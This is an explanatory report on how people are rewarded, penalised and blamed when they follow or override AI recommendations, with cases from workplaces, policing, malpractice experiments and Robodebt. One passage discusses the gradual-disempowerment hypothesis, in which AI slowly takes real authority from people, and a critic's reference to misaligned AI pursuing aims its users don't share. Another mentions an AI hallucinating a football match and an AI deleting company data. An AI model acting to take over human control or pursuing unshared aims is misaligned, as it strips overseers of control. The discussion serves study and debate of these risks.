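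The reports on these large companies are more about reviews and promotions than dismissals. Andrew Anagnost, chief executive of the software company Autodesk, said the few people who held out against AI "probably won't survive long term". This is a prediction about their careers, though employees might reasonably hear it as a threat.

Most of these policies do not directly pressure anyone to agree with an AI recommendation. An Accenture manager could log in every week and reject every recommendation she reads. Meta's count of lines of code comes closer to measuring agreement, because an engineer who discards what the AI wrote has fewer lines to count.

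Technology companies may also have a commercial reason to insist that employees use AI. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on the future of work, told the Journal that firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google will find their AI tools harder to sell if the tools don't work well within the companies themselves. An employer with that motive may care that employees are seen using AI even where it does little to improve their work.

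Employees can respond to such measures without changing much about how they make decisions. Joshua Brown, head of security at the software company Spektrum Labs, warned IT Brew that people may use AI badly just to meet a requirement in their reviews. He gave the example of an employer that demands 40 hours of AI use a month without saying what for.

### Pretending that the AI did it

Some managers appear to go further and give AI credit for work they did themselves. Enriquez interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months from spring 2025. She reports that they felt pressure to make their companies' AI projects look successful and feared for their jobs in a weak labour market. When a tool failed to produce a usable draft, some wrote one themselves and pretended the AI had done it. Others felt they had to post on LinkedIn about their exciting uses of AI.

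Enriquez published this in an opinion article without explaining how she found the managers, which industries they worked in or how many reported each experience. People unhappy about AI at work may have been more willing to talk to her. The interviews can therefore show that this behaviour exists, but not how common it is. The managers also described what they feared, which may be worse than what their employers would have done.

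If the behaviour is common, an executive who looks at log-ins and success stories will think that AI is doing more than it is, and will have good reason to demand more of it. Researchers who use the same records would also overestimate how much people rely on AI.

Other workers worry about being penalised for using AI. Upwork freelancers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see their reliance on it, and Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?* retells two Business Insider stories in which admitting to AI use seems to have hurt people professionally. Deepak, who works in IT at a large technology company, told his managers that coding agents did his routine work. He said the managers then credited AI with everything he did well, and his promotion was delayed.

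The second story is more ambiguous. Aubrey, a healthcare analyst, had used a chatbot for a small part of a project that took her over a year. Her manager wanted her to emphasise the chatbot's role, then told senior leaders during her presentation that she had built the project in a minute with AI. Her annual review a few weeks later was negative, partly because of the presentation. She may have been penalised for using AI or for giving it too little credit. Both stories rely only on the workers' accounts, but they suggest how an employer can demand that people use AI and then think less of them for using it.

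### The police chief and the match that never happened

Relying on AI can also harm a career when the AI is wrong. In January 2026 Craig Guildford retired as chief constable of West Midlands Police in England after false AI output appeared in one of his force's reports. The error was one of many factors in his departure.

The report concerned a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the force recommended keeping Maccabi's fans away, and a local safety advisory group agreed. After public criticism, the force wrote a longer report for another meeting of the group on 24 October. That report described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place.

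*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary views of the chief inspector of constabulary, who reviews how well police forces work. An interviewee told his inspectors that the false match was a hallucination from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies, and the match is the only one he connects with AI. For example, the report claimed that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers over several days when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024, but their commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police said that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

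Cooke attributes the imbalance to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The Home Secretary told MPs that the force spoke to police in the Netherlands but not in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It also consulted the local Jewish community too late and mishandled sensitive intelligence.

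The false match probably did little to cause the ban. The advisory group had given its advice eight days before the match appeared in the written report, and Cooke found no sign of the match in the earlier briefings. But he adds that the inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

Guildford made matters worse for himself by telling the inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report, and he repeated this to a parliamentary committee on 6 January. He had blamed a Google search. In a later letter to MPs, quoted by Steerpike, he admitted that Copilot had been used and said his earlier belief was honest and based on what he had been told. On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in him, citing confirmation bias and a failure of leadership, according to The Journal's *UK's West Midlands Police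 admits 'mistakes made'*.

The chief constable retired two days later, blaming a "political and media frenzy" that he said was harming the force (Jacques, 2026, *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*).

Guildford did not lose his career by following an AI recommendation, because Copilot recommended nothing and nobody has suggested that he ran the search himself. A member of his staff may be a better example. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police in England and Wales, said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings (IOPC, 2026). Guildford allegedly failed to make sure that an influential document was properly checked. The investigators have reached no findings,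 and disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

### Has anyone measured the penalty?

None of this evidence comes from a dataset that links individual overrides to pay, promotion or dismissal. The bail studies compare judges' overrides with defendants' behaviour, the naviHealth reporting describes dismissals without counting them, and the employers in the table reportedly track how much people use AI rather than whether they override it. Some companies may well hold the necessary records, but unless researchers can study them, nobody can say whether people are usually penalised for an override or how large the penalty usually is.

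Such records would need careful interpretation. If people who override often are also dismissed often, their employer may be punishing them for overriding at all, or only for overriding badly. Lynch's two reasons show the same difficulty in a single case.

The reported change in naviHealth's target would help to separate these explanations. A case manager whose patients stayed 2% longer than predicted would have met the target in 2022 and missed it in 2023, even if her work did not change. If the company punished departures, her reviews should have worsened relative to those of colleagues who stayed within 1% in both years. This comparison would resemble Albright's in Kentucky, but it would need personnel records that nobody has made public.

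### Could these pressures add up to a loss of human control?

Kulveit and co-authors (2025) argue that people could gradually lose control of society without any AI system seizing power. Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In this scenario, AI becomes more capable than human experts in many connected fields, and human influence declines in each of them. AI replaces workers and takes over economic decisions, AI-generated content comes to shape culture, and government becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI in which citizens have little say. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process is effectively irreversible.

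This is the loan officer's situation on a much larger scale. Officials, managers and voters would keep their formal authority while AI systems acquired the real authority. But extending the argument from one office to a whole society requires several premises.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that organisations push their members to hand decisions to AI. Some employers reward the use of AI, and naviHealth allegedly punished people for departing from it, but evaluators and colleagues also mark people down for relying on it. The managers Enriquez studied did the work themselves and credited AI, so AI had less influence in their offices than it appeared to.

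When naviHealth's case managers lost discretion, control seems to have passed to executives, who chose the 1% target and could have changed it back to 3%. This counts against another premise of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, that the control people lose passes to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic, makes a similar objection to the whole hypothesis. It argues that in the most convincing versions, either the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users don't share, or power ends up with a few people. The critic argues that even if human labour became worthless, people who own capital would still receive an income from it. The few people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to act on the answer. The critic guesses that everyone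 losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

That reply depends on whose aims the AI serves. A tool like nH Predict could do exactly what an insurer wanted and still cut short the care of patients who needed more. So far, insurers have also needed human staff, some of whom object. STAT based part of its investigation on what naviHealth employees told it, which they couldn't have done if software had replaced them. A concentration of power might therefore be harder to detect and resist once fewer people are needed to carry out decisions. This doesn't show that everyone would lose control, but the milder outcome may be more serious than it first seems.

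The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. The bail research gives this some support, because most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But bail has a fairly clear legal aim, and many of the decisions that concern Kulveit and co-authors have no aim that everyone accepts.

The hypothesis also assumes that nothing stops the process. Jedlička objects that it includes feedback that worsens the risks but leaves out feedback that limits them, such as political conflict and organised opposition. The cases above include plenty of opposition. Journalists exposed naviHealth's target, families sued, and a police inspector showed what was wrong with a faulty report within three months. Pennsylvania's judges ignored a tool they thought useless.

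Opposition can be slow, though. Almost three years after the families sued UnitedHealth, their case had not reached trial. The critic suggests that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge. But if the 0.2% figure is right, almost no patients who were denied care appealed, and a problem that few people report may take a long time to emerge.

People's beliefs about AI can also lead to behaviour that keeps those beliefs from being corrected. Jedlička compares technological change to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Jedlička argues that people's interpretations could turn society against AI. They could also work in AI's favour. If executives believe that AI is succeeding and their managers fake the evidence, the executives will see no reason to slow down. The critic, who tries to construct the strongest version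 of the hypothesis, imagines something similar on a larger scale, in which people come to prefer AI systems that play down what humanity is losing.

The claim that the process is irreversible has the least support. NaviHealth could have relaxed its target and Accenture could stop counting log-ins, probably within a day. Reversal would be harder for an organisation that no longer had staff who could do the work without the system. Jedlička lists this kind of lock-in among the mechanisms that could shape the future of AI, but none of these employers is known to have reached that point.

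## After harm, do outsiders blame the person who followed the AI or the one who overrode it?

Employers can watch how their staff use AI for months or years, but a jury usually sees one decision, after it has ended badly, and has to judge whether the person who made it was careful enough. The evidence may include whether that person followed or overrode an AI recommendation. Researchers have studied these judgements mainly with mock jurors, members of the public who read about an invented case and give a verdict.

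Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the likely verdict still affects the settlement. Suppose a patient claims $400,000. If both sides think he has a 50% chance of winning before a jury, his claim is worth about $200,000, leaving legal costs aside. If the doctor overrode an AI and this raises the patient's chance to 75%, the claim is worth about $300,000. Sums of this size are realistic in radiology, where payments averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

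Expecting blame also affects how people work before anyone sues. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if their own assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from an AI's. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008), 118 audit practitioners relied more on a computerised aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. In related research, auditors appeared to follow even an unrealistic recommendation when the risks were high, and those who relied heavily on it believed this would help them defend themselves in court.

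### Two ways to look reasonable

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how people judge a doctor who follows or rejects an AI recommendation, using a nationally representative sample of Americans in March 2020. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system, which the hospital used routinely, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

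Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Including those participants did not change the results.

| Dose the patient received | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overrode the AI |
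|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Participants gave the doctor more credit for following the AI than for giving the standard dose. Following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it.

A real doctor can choose between only two of the four cells, because the AI has already made its recommendation. If it recommends the standard dose, she scores 5.77 by accepting and 3.87 by rejecting, so accepting is much safer. If it recommends the nonstandard dose, she scores 5.09 by accepting and 4.55 by rejecting. In this experiment, rejecting nonstandard advice and giving standard care offered doctors no extra protection, although legal scholars had warned that following unusual AI advice would expose them to lawsuits.

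Tobia and colleagues found no sign that these averages combined two distinct groups of jurors, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about standard care. Ratings in each version clustered around a single peak, and 77% of participants rated both considerations at or above the midpoint for importance.

In the experiment, the AI's advice was wrong when the doctor followed it and right when she rejected it. Participants may therefore have been reacting to her rejection of correct advice, and the experiment cannot separate this from their reaction to the override itself. They might judge a doctor less harshly for overriding the AI if the patient would have been harmed by either dose.

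Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with doctors at four German university hospitals. German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on independent medical experts, so the doctors stood in for those experts. The table shows how many points following the AI added to the rating, calculated from the published averages.

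| Participants | Patient received the standard dose | Patient received the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| American adults, 2023 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The 0.07 and the 0.24 could easily be due to chance. The direction is the same throughout, and Tacconelli and colleagues treat the American result as a successful replication. But the benefit of following the AI was only about a third as large as in 2020, perhaps because attitudes to AI had changed or because the two samples differed. The German doctors rated following the AI as about equally reasonable whether it had recommended the standard dose or the unusual one, so a court-appointed expert might not blame a colleague for following unorthodox advice.

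### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Radiologists face a similar problem when an AI marks a scan as abnormal and they read it as clear. The AI doesn't propose a treatment, so its output is closer to a prediction than to a recommendation. Still, reporting the scan as clear is much like overriding a recommendation.

Bernstein and co-authors tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, with two invented lawsuits that 652 and 682 people judged. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after treatment came too late. There were five versions of each. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either learned how often it made mistakes or did not. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates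 legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

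Disagreeing with the AI hurt this radiologist's reputation more than agreeing with it helped, an effect the researchers call an "AI penalty". The drop from 56% to 50% when the AI agreed could be chance, since each version had only about 130 people. The rise to nearly three-quarters when it disagreed is harder to put down to chance.

The error rates made a large difference. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know otherwise. The figures can also help jurors see the case as it looked at the time. Suppose three out of four scans the AI marks as abnormal turn out to be clear. A radiologist who dismisses a warning will then usually be right, but only the patients she was wrong about can sue. Without the error rate, a jury would not know how many false alarms she had seen.

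It is less obvious why an error rate would help a radiologist who agreed with the AI. Hearing the rate may remind jurors that even a good system misses things. If the rate is low, they may also infer that the bleed was unusually hard to see.

### Reading the scan twice

Blame also depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 people read about a 50-year-old man whose brain scan an AI had correctly marked as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result on the screen. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

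In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading of the images, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The 52.9% is close to the 56% for a radiologist who worked without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same hypothetical case. The second reading therefore seems to have removed most of the penalty, although comparing results across experiments is a bit risky.

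The researchers did not investigate why the second reading helped. Jurors might reward the extra effort, or they might respect a professional who formed an independent view before looking at the AI's. The reason matters to hospitals because forming an independent view first might take less time than two full readings. It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

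Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if radiologists know about the penalty, they may stop contradicting the AI even when they think it is wrong. Patients would then have unnecessary tests and worry about the results, and health care would cost everyone more.

### Auditors, tax preparers and judges

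Some of the closest evidence for business decisions comes from research on auditors that predates modern AI. In the 1980s and early 1990s, accounting firms under threat of litigation introduced decision aids partly to create a standard they could defend in court. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993) warned in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes* that such a standard could have serious consequences for auditors who did not follow it. A court might treat a firm's own tool as evidence of what a normal auditor would have done.

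Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) tested how jurors assign responsibility for a failed audit. When a decision aid was highly reliable, jurors held the auditor more responsible if she had overridden it than if she had not used it, and less responsible if she had followed it, even though the aid had turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to how responsible they held her.

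That last result is encouraging because it suggests that jurors do not reward people for blindly following any machine. It also fits the radiology experiments, where information about errors changed the verdicts. But in *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, Rufus asked 226 qualified jurors about a lawsuit against a tax preparer. Following the aid reduced the preparer's liability whether or not the aid was reliable. Jurors may therefore not always discount a poor system, even when told how poor it is.

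All of this also holds when the adviser is a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which people could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to an environmental cause. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either GPT-4 or a person. A separate group of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the person punished.

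Evaluators spent an average of 4.34 points punishing someone who followed selfish advice, 5.41 on someone who was selfish without advice, and 6.12 on someone who was selfish despite advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from the AI or a person made no difference to the punishment, although evaluators saw people who had followed selfish advice as more responsible if it came from the AI.

The evaluators also slightly punished people who had chosen the generous option, spending 1.92 points on those who had received no advice and 2.24 on those who had rejected a human adviser's suggestion to be selfish. The difference is tiny but notable, because the second group had ignored bad advice and done what most people would approve of. The other experiments can't isolate a penalty for departing from advice, because the person who departed from it was also proved wrong.

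Outsiders may judge people differently for handing over a decision entirely than for taking advice. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggests that after a bad outcome, observers may be more lenient towards someone who delegated a task to a machine than towards someone who delegated it to a person.

Judges may be an exception. In survey experiments on three representative American samples, whether a judge agreed with an algorithm did not generally change how much people blamed her. However, people with more trust in elites put more blame on a judge who disagreed with the algorithm, and people who thought a judge was abdicating responsibility by agreeing with it blamed her for that. If these results are right, a bail judge who detains people because she is afraid to contradict an algorithm may fear blame that most of the public would not place on her.

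### What if jurors can blame the AI?

In the experiments on doctors and radiologists, participants could assign fault only to the person who made the decision, not to the AI, the hospital or the vendor. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Each juror read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or an AI that deleted a company's data.

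Of the 190 participants who passed checks on both stories, 36% blamed the AI at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be legally at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. The table shows one participant's answers about a leaked manuscript.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
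| If the deployer had taken the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares had grown in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant moved the AI's share of the fault, and some of the deployer's, to the victim and the user. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than if the deployer had taken over the AI's share. On a stricter test, 26 of 95 responses increased their shares by more than simple rescaling would. Participants then saw what each party would pay under various American rules, but they rarely changed a party's percentage enough to cross a threshold that would have made a large difference to the payment.

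Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that mock jurors may blame a doctor partly for what they would rather blame on the AI, though the study did not compare people who followed an AI recommendation with people who overrode one. This is most likely when the doctor followed bad advice, since an AI that gave good advice has done nothing to be blamed for. If jurors could blame the AI as well, they might blame doctors who followed it even less, at least until a court ruled that someone else had to bear the AI's share.

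### From a survey to a courtroom

Most of these participants read a short text and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses for days and then argue with each other. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, also observe that the NEJM AI participants had fewer details than real jurors would. In a malpractice trial, each side would bring an expert, one presumably arguing that the doctor should have followed the AI and the other that she was right not to. Tobia and colleagues note that nobody knows whether jurors would tend to side with the expert who favours the AI.

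Hindsight affects every result. *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* distinguishes two effects: people overestimate how likely an outcome was once they know it happened, and they rate a decision lower because it ended badly. Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations*, describe the influence of outcomes in lawsuits against auditors as robust. Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that the consequences of a failed audit can change how much care jurors think the auditor should have taken. An AI warning that proved correct probably strengthens these effects, because it is written evidence that someone could have foreseen the harm.

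Harm occurs in every mock trial, so those experiments also leave out overrides that prevent it. In other experiments, on medical triage, tax filing and student grading, people who overrode an AI received more blame when the result was bad but more credit when it was good.

Overrides that prevent harm also reduce legal risk. In an invented example, a jury would find against a doctor 50% of the time if she followed the AI and harmed a patient, and 75% of the time if she overrode it and harmed one. Suppose that following the AI carries a 12% risk of harm and that every injured patient sues. Her risk of losing a lawsuit is then 6% (12% × 50%) if she follows it. If she is confident that her own treatment carries a 4% risk of harm, overriding the AI lowers her legal risk to 3% (4% × 75%). Her legal risk is the same either way if her treatment carries an 8% risk of harm. Between 8% and 12%, her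 treatment is safer for the patient but legally riskier for her, so juries' harsher treatment of overrides distorts her decision mainly when she thinks her treatment is only slightly safer than the AI's.

It is also unclear how well the results apply outside medicine. Auditors and tax preparers are the nearest equivalents to a loan officer, and none of these experiments asked participants to judge a lender or a corporate manager. If the baker defaulted, the bank would bear the loss, and the officer would more likely answer to her head of lending than to a jury. The head of lending would know the system's record and the officer's, which should reduce the penalty for a reasonable override.

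Tacconelli and colleagues say courts have decided too few negligence cases about medical AI to check the experiments against, but that may change soon. In a September 2026 opinion article cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation, other than that the system produced it, and to write that reason down.

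## Whom do organisations hold responsible when AI-guided work goes wrong?

An organisation can decide for itself who answers for a mistake, whereas a jury can only choose among the parties to a lawsuit. Many organisations seem not to have decided. In October 2026 the Wharton business school published Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*, a survey it ran with the market research firm GBK Collective. One question concerned "consequential" errors by AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as recommend them.

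Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that more than 1,000 business leaders disagreed about who is responsible. About a quarter named the employee who used the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure. If these rounded figures are right, two leaders picked at random would give the same answer about one time in five.

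The leaders' disagreement extended to systems that involve people. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of the survey, reports that 48% of managers let AI do work that a person must approve, and that another 35% use it for suggestions or drafts. Only 17% let it act on its own, with monitoring or spot checks. Jeremy Korst, who helped lead the study, said that when he asks senior executives who would answer for an agent's mistake, the most common reply is that they have never thought about it.

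A mistake described by Leeron Walter, an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, shows why leaders might disagree about whom to hold responsible. An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate customer emails, but wrote faulty instructions, and the system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. A manager may have approved the project, and a risk team could have required a limit on how many emails the system sent unchecked. All three could share responsibility in the sense that they contributed to the harm, but accountability is harder to share because someone has to explain what happened.

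Surveys that offer different options get different answers. When the research company GWI asked British business leaders about responsibility for decisions informed by AI, 34% said it was shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. The share naming the AI provider was about twice as high as in the Wharton survey, perhaps because GWI's list, as reported, included neither the manager nor the risk team.

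Organisations can formally assign responsibility for AI and still have considerable confusion about it. In an IBM survey of more than 3,000 leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 98% of executives said their organisation had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level (TechRadar, *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*). But in another IBM survey, of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control (*CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026)). Only 34% of top executives told the consultancy Pearl Meyer that it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI (Gerut (2026), *Companies are spending trillions on AI*).

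### What happens when the AI is called an employee?

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

The researchers then tested whether this affects how managers check an AI's work. In an experiment conducted in January 2025, according to the draft, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that the documents came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee.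 The analysis covers 813 managers and excludes the many surveyed who did not take part and the few who failed an attention check.

The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1, based on the share of errors the manager found and the share of flagged passages that contained errors. For example, a manager who flagged eight passages, four of them correctly, in documents with ten errors would have found 40% of the errors with 50% of the flags correct, and would score 0.44. Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, their leaders, the AI system and others.

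| | All managers: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | AI already on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for finding errors | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for further review | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

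None of the changes was statistically significant across the full group of managers. Among managers whose organisation chart already included AI, calling it an employee lowered the score by 16%, raised requests for further review by 44% and shifted some responsibility from the manager to the AI. These managers still assigned themselves about 42% of the responsibility and the AI about 27%.

If 23% of the managers in the experiment belonged to the subgroup, it included only about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each description. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a 95% range of 5 to 39 points for the rise in requests for review, so the effect could be small or very large. The draft's charts show 90% ranges, which are narrower than the usual 95% ranges and make the results look more certain.

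Companies that list AI on their organisation charts also tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, and none did. The measures also moved in directions that make sense together, which is reassuring.

But the descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started" using it, while those in the other group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Managers might check the work of a new AI system more carefully than that of one they have worked with for six months, whether it is called a tool or an employee.

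The extra requests for review are not obviously a failure either. The researchers paid managers for requesting a review if they had caught less than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most. A manager who had checked badly was therefore right to ask for help, although at a real company someone else would have to do the extra work. According to the draft's text, calling the drafter a human employee had almost no effect on these requests in the subgroup, but its chart shows a fall of about 14 points.

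News coverage has sometimes presented this as a general finding. A summary by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, says the approach shifts accountability away from people, but HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* correctly notes that the label barely mattered for most managers. The result is best read as a plausible warning for companies that have already given AI a formal position.

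Managers may hand responsibility for mistakes to AI, which cannot bear it. One manager told the researchers that after an AI's mistake "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". But Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, pointed out to Fortune (2026) that the company can't dismiss the technology or give it a performance review. Somebody in the organisation will still have to answer for the mistake, possibly the manager who thought the technology was responsible.

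### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may sometimes be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can change its behaviour in ways that neither its makers nor its operators can predict.
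3. So for some harms, nobody had enough knowledge or control.
4. So for those harms, nobody is responsible.

Critics mostly attack the third step. Suppose the baker's bank uses a scoring system that keeps learning from new loans. After a few unrelated defaults, it starts recommending that the bank refuse bakers. Nobody programmed or foresaw this, but the bank chose to use a learning system and could have checked every month whether any trade was faring unusually badly. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson similarly argued that whether such gaps arise depends on human choices as well as the technology.

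This reply has limits. A careful organisation might still face a harm it had no reason to expect, or the harm might result from small choices by so many people that none of them deserves much blame. Even then, the bank could decide in advance who has to explain the system's results, since a person can be accountable for something she didn't cause.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was worried that human operators get too much of the blame when automated systems fail. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, but in her account the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

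Elish argues that automation takes control away from operators while leaving them formally in charge. When something goes wrong, people look for the nearest human who could have acted, and they overlook the designers and managers who limited what that person could do. The operator therefore takes more blame than her control warrants. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control.

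In a later, less clear-cut case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. US accident investigators criticised Uber's oversight, but they also found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she may have deserved some of the blame even if she was also a crumple zone for the company.

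An organisation could again reply that it can choose who has control. It could give the loan officer more than four minutes per file, or hold the executive who designed the process responsible for it. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, says in the same article that a deployer cannot give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. That view is reasonable up to a point, though software companies have an interest in it.

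This is more a remedy for the problem Elish describes than an objection to her argument. She complains that organisations often leave a person in charge in name only, and the executives who could change this arrangement are the ones it protects.

Two government scandals can partly test Matthias's and Elish's accounts, because official inquiries later established much of what people knew and did. If Matthias's account fits a scandal, the evidence should show that nobody knew enough to prevent the harm, and if Elish's fits, it should show that junior staff were blamed for decisions that others made.

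### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme, which did not use AI, matched benefit records with annual income from the tax office. Where it lacked better information, it divided that income evenly across the year.

Suppose a student earned 26,000 Australian dollars by working for half a year and claimed benefits in the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Robodebt would divide her earnings by 26 fortnights and assume she had earned 1,000 dollars in each, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. If she couldn't produce old payslips, or never saw the letter asking for them, she could be asked to repay benefits she had been entitled to. Previously, staff would usually have investigated the discrepancy themselves. Robodebt removed most of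 that checking and left recipients to prove the debt wrong.

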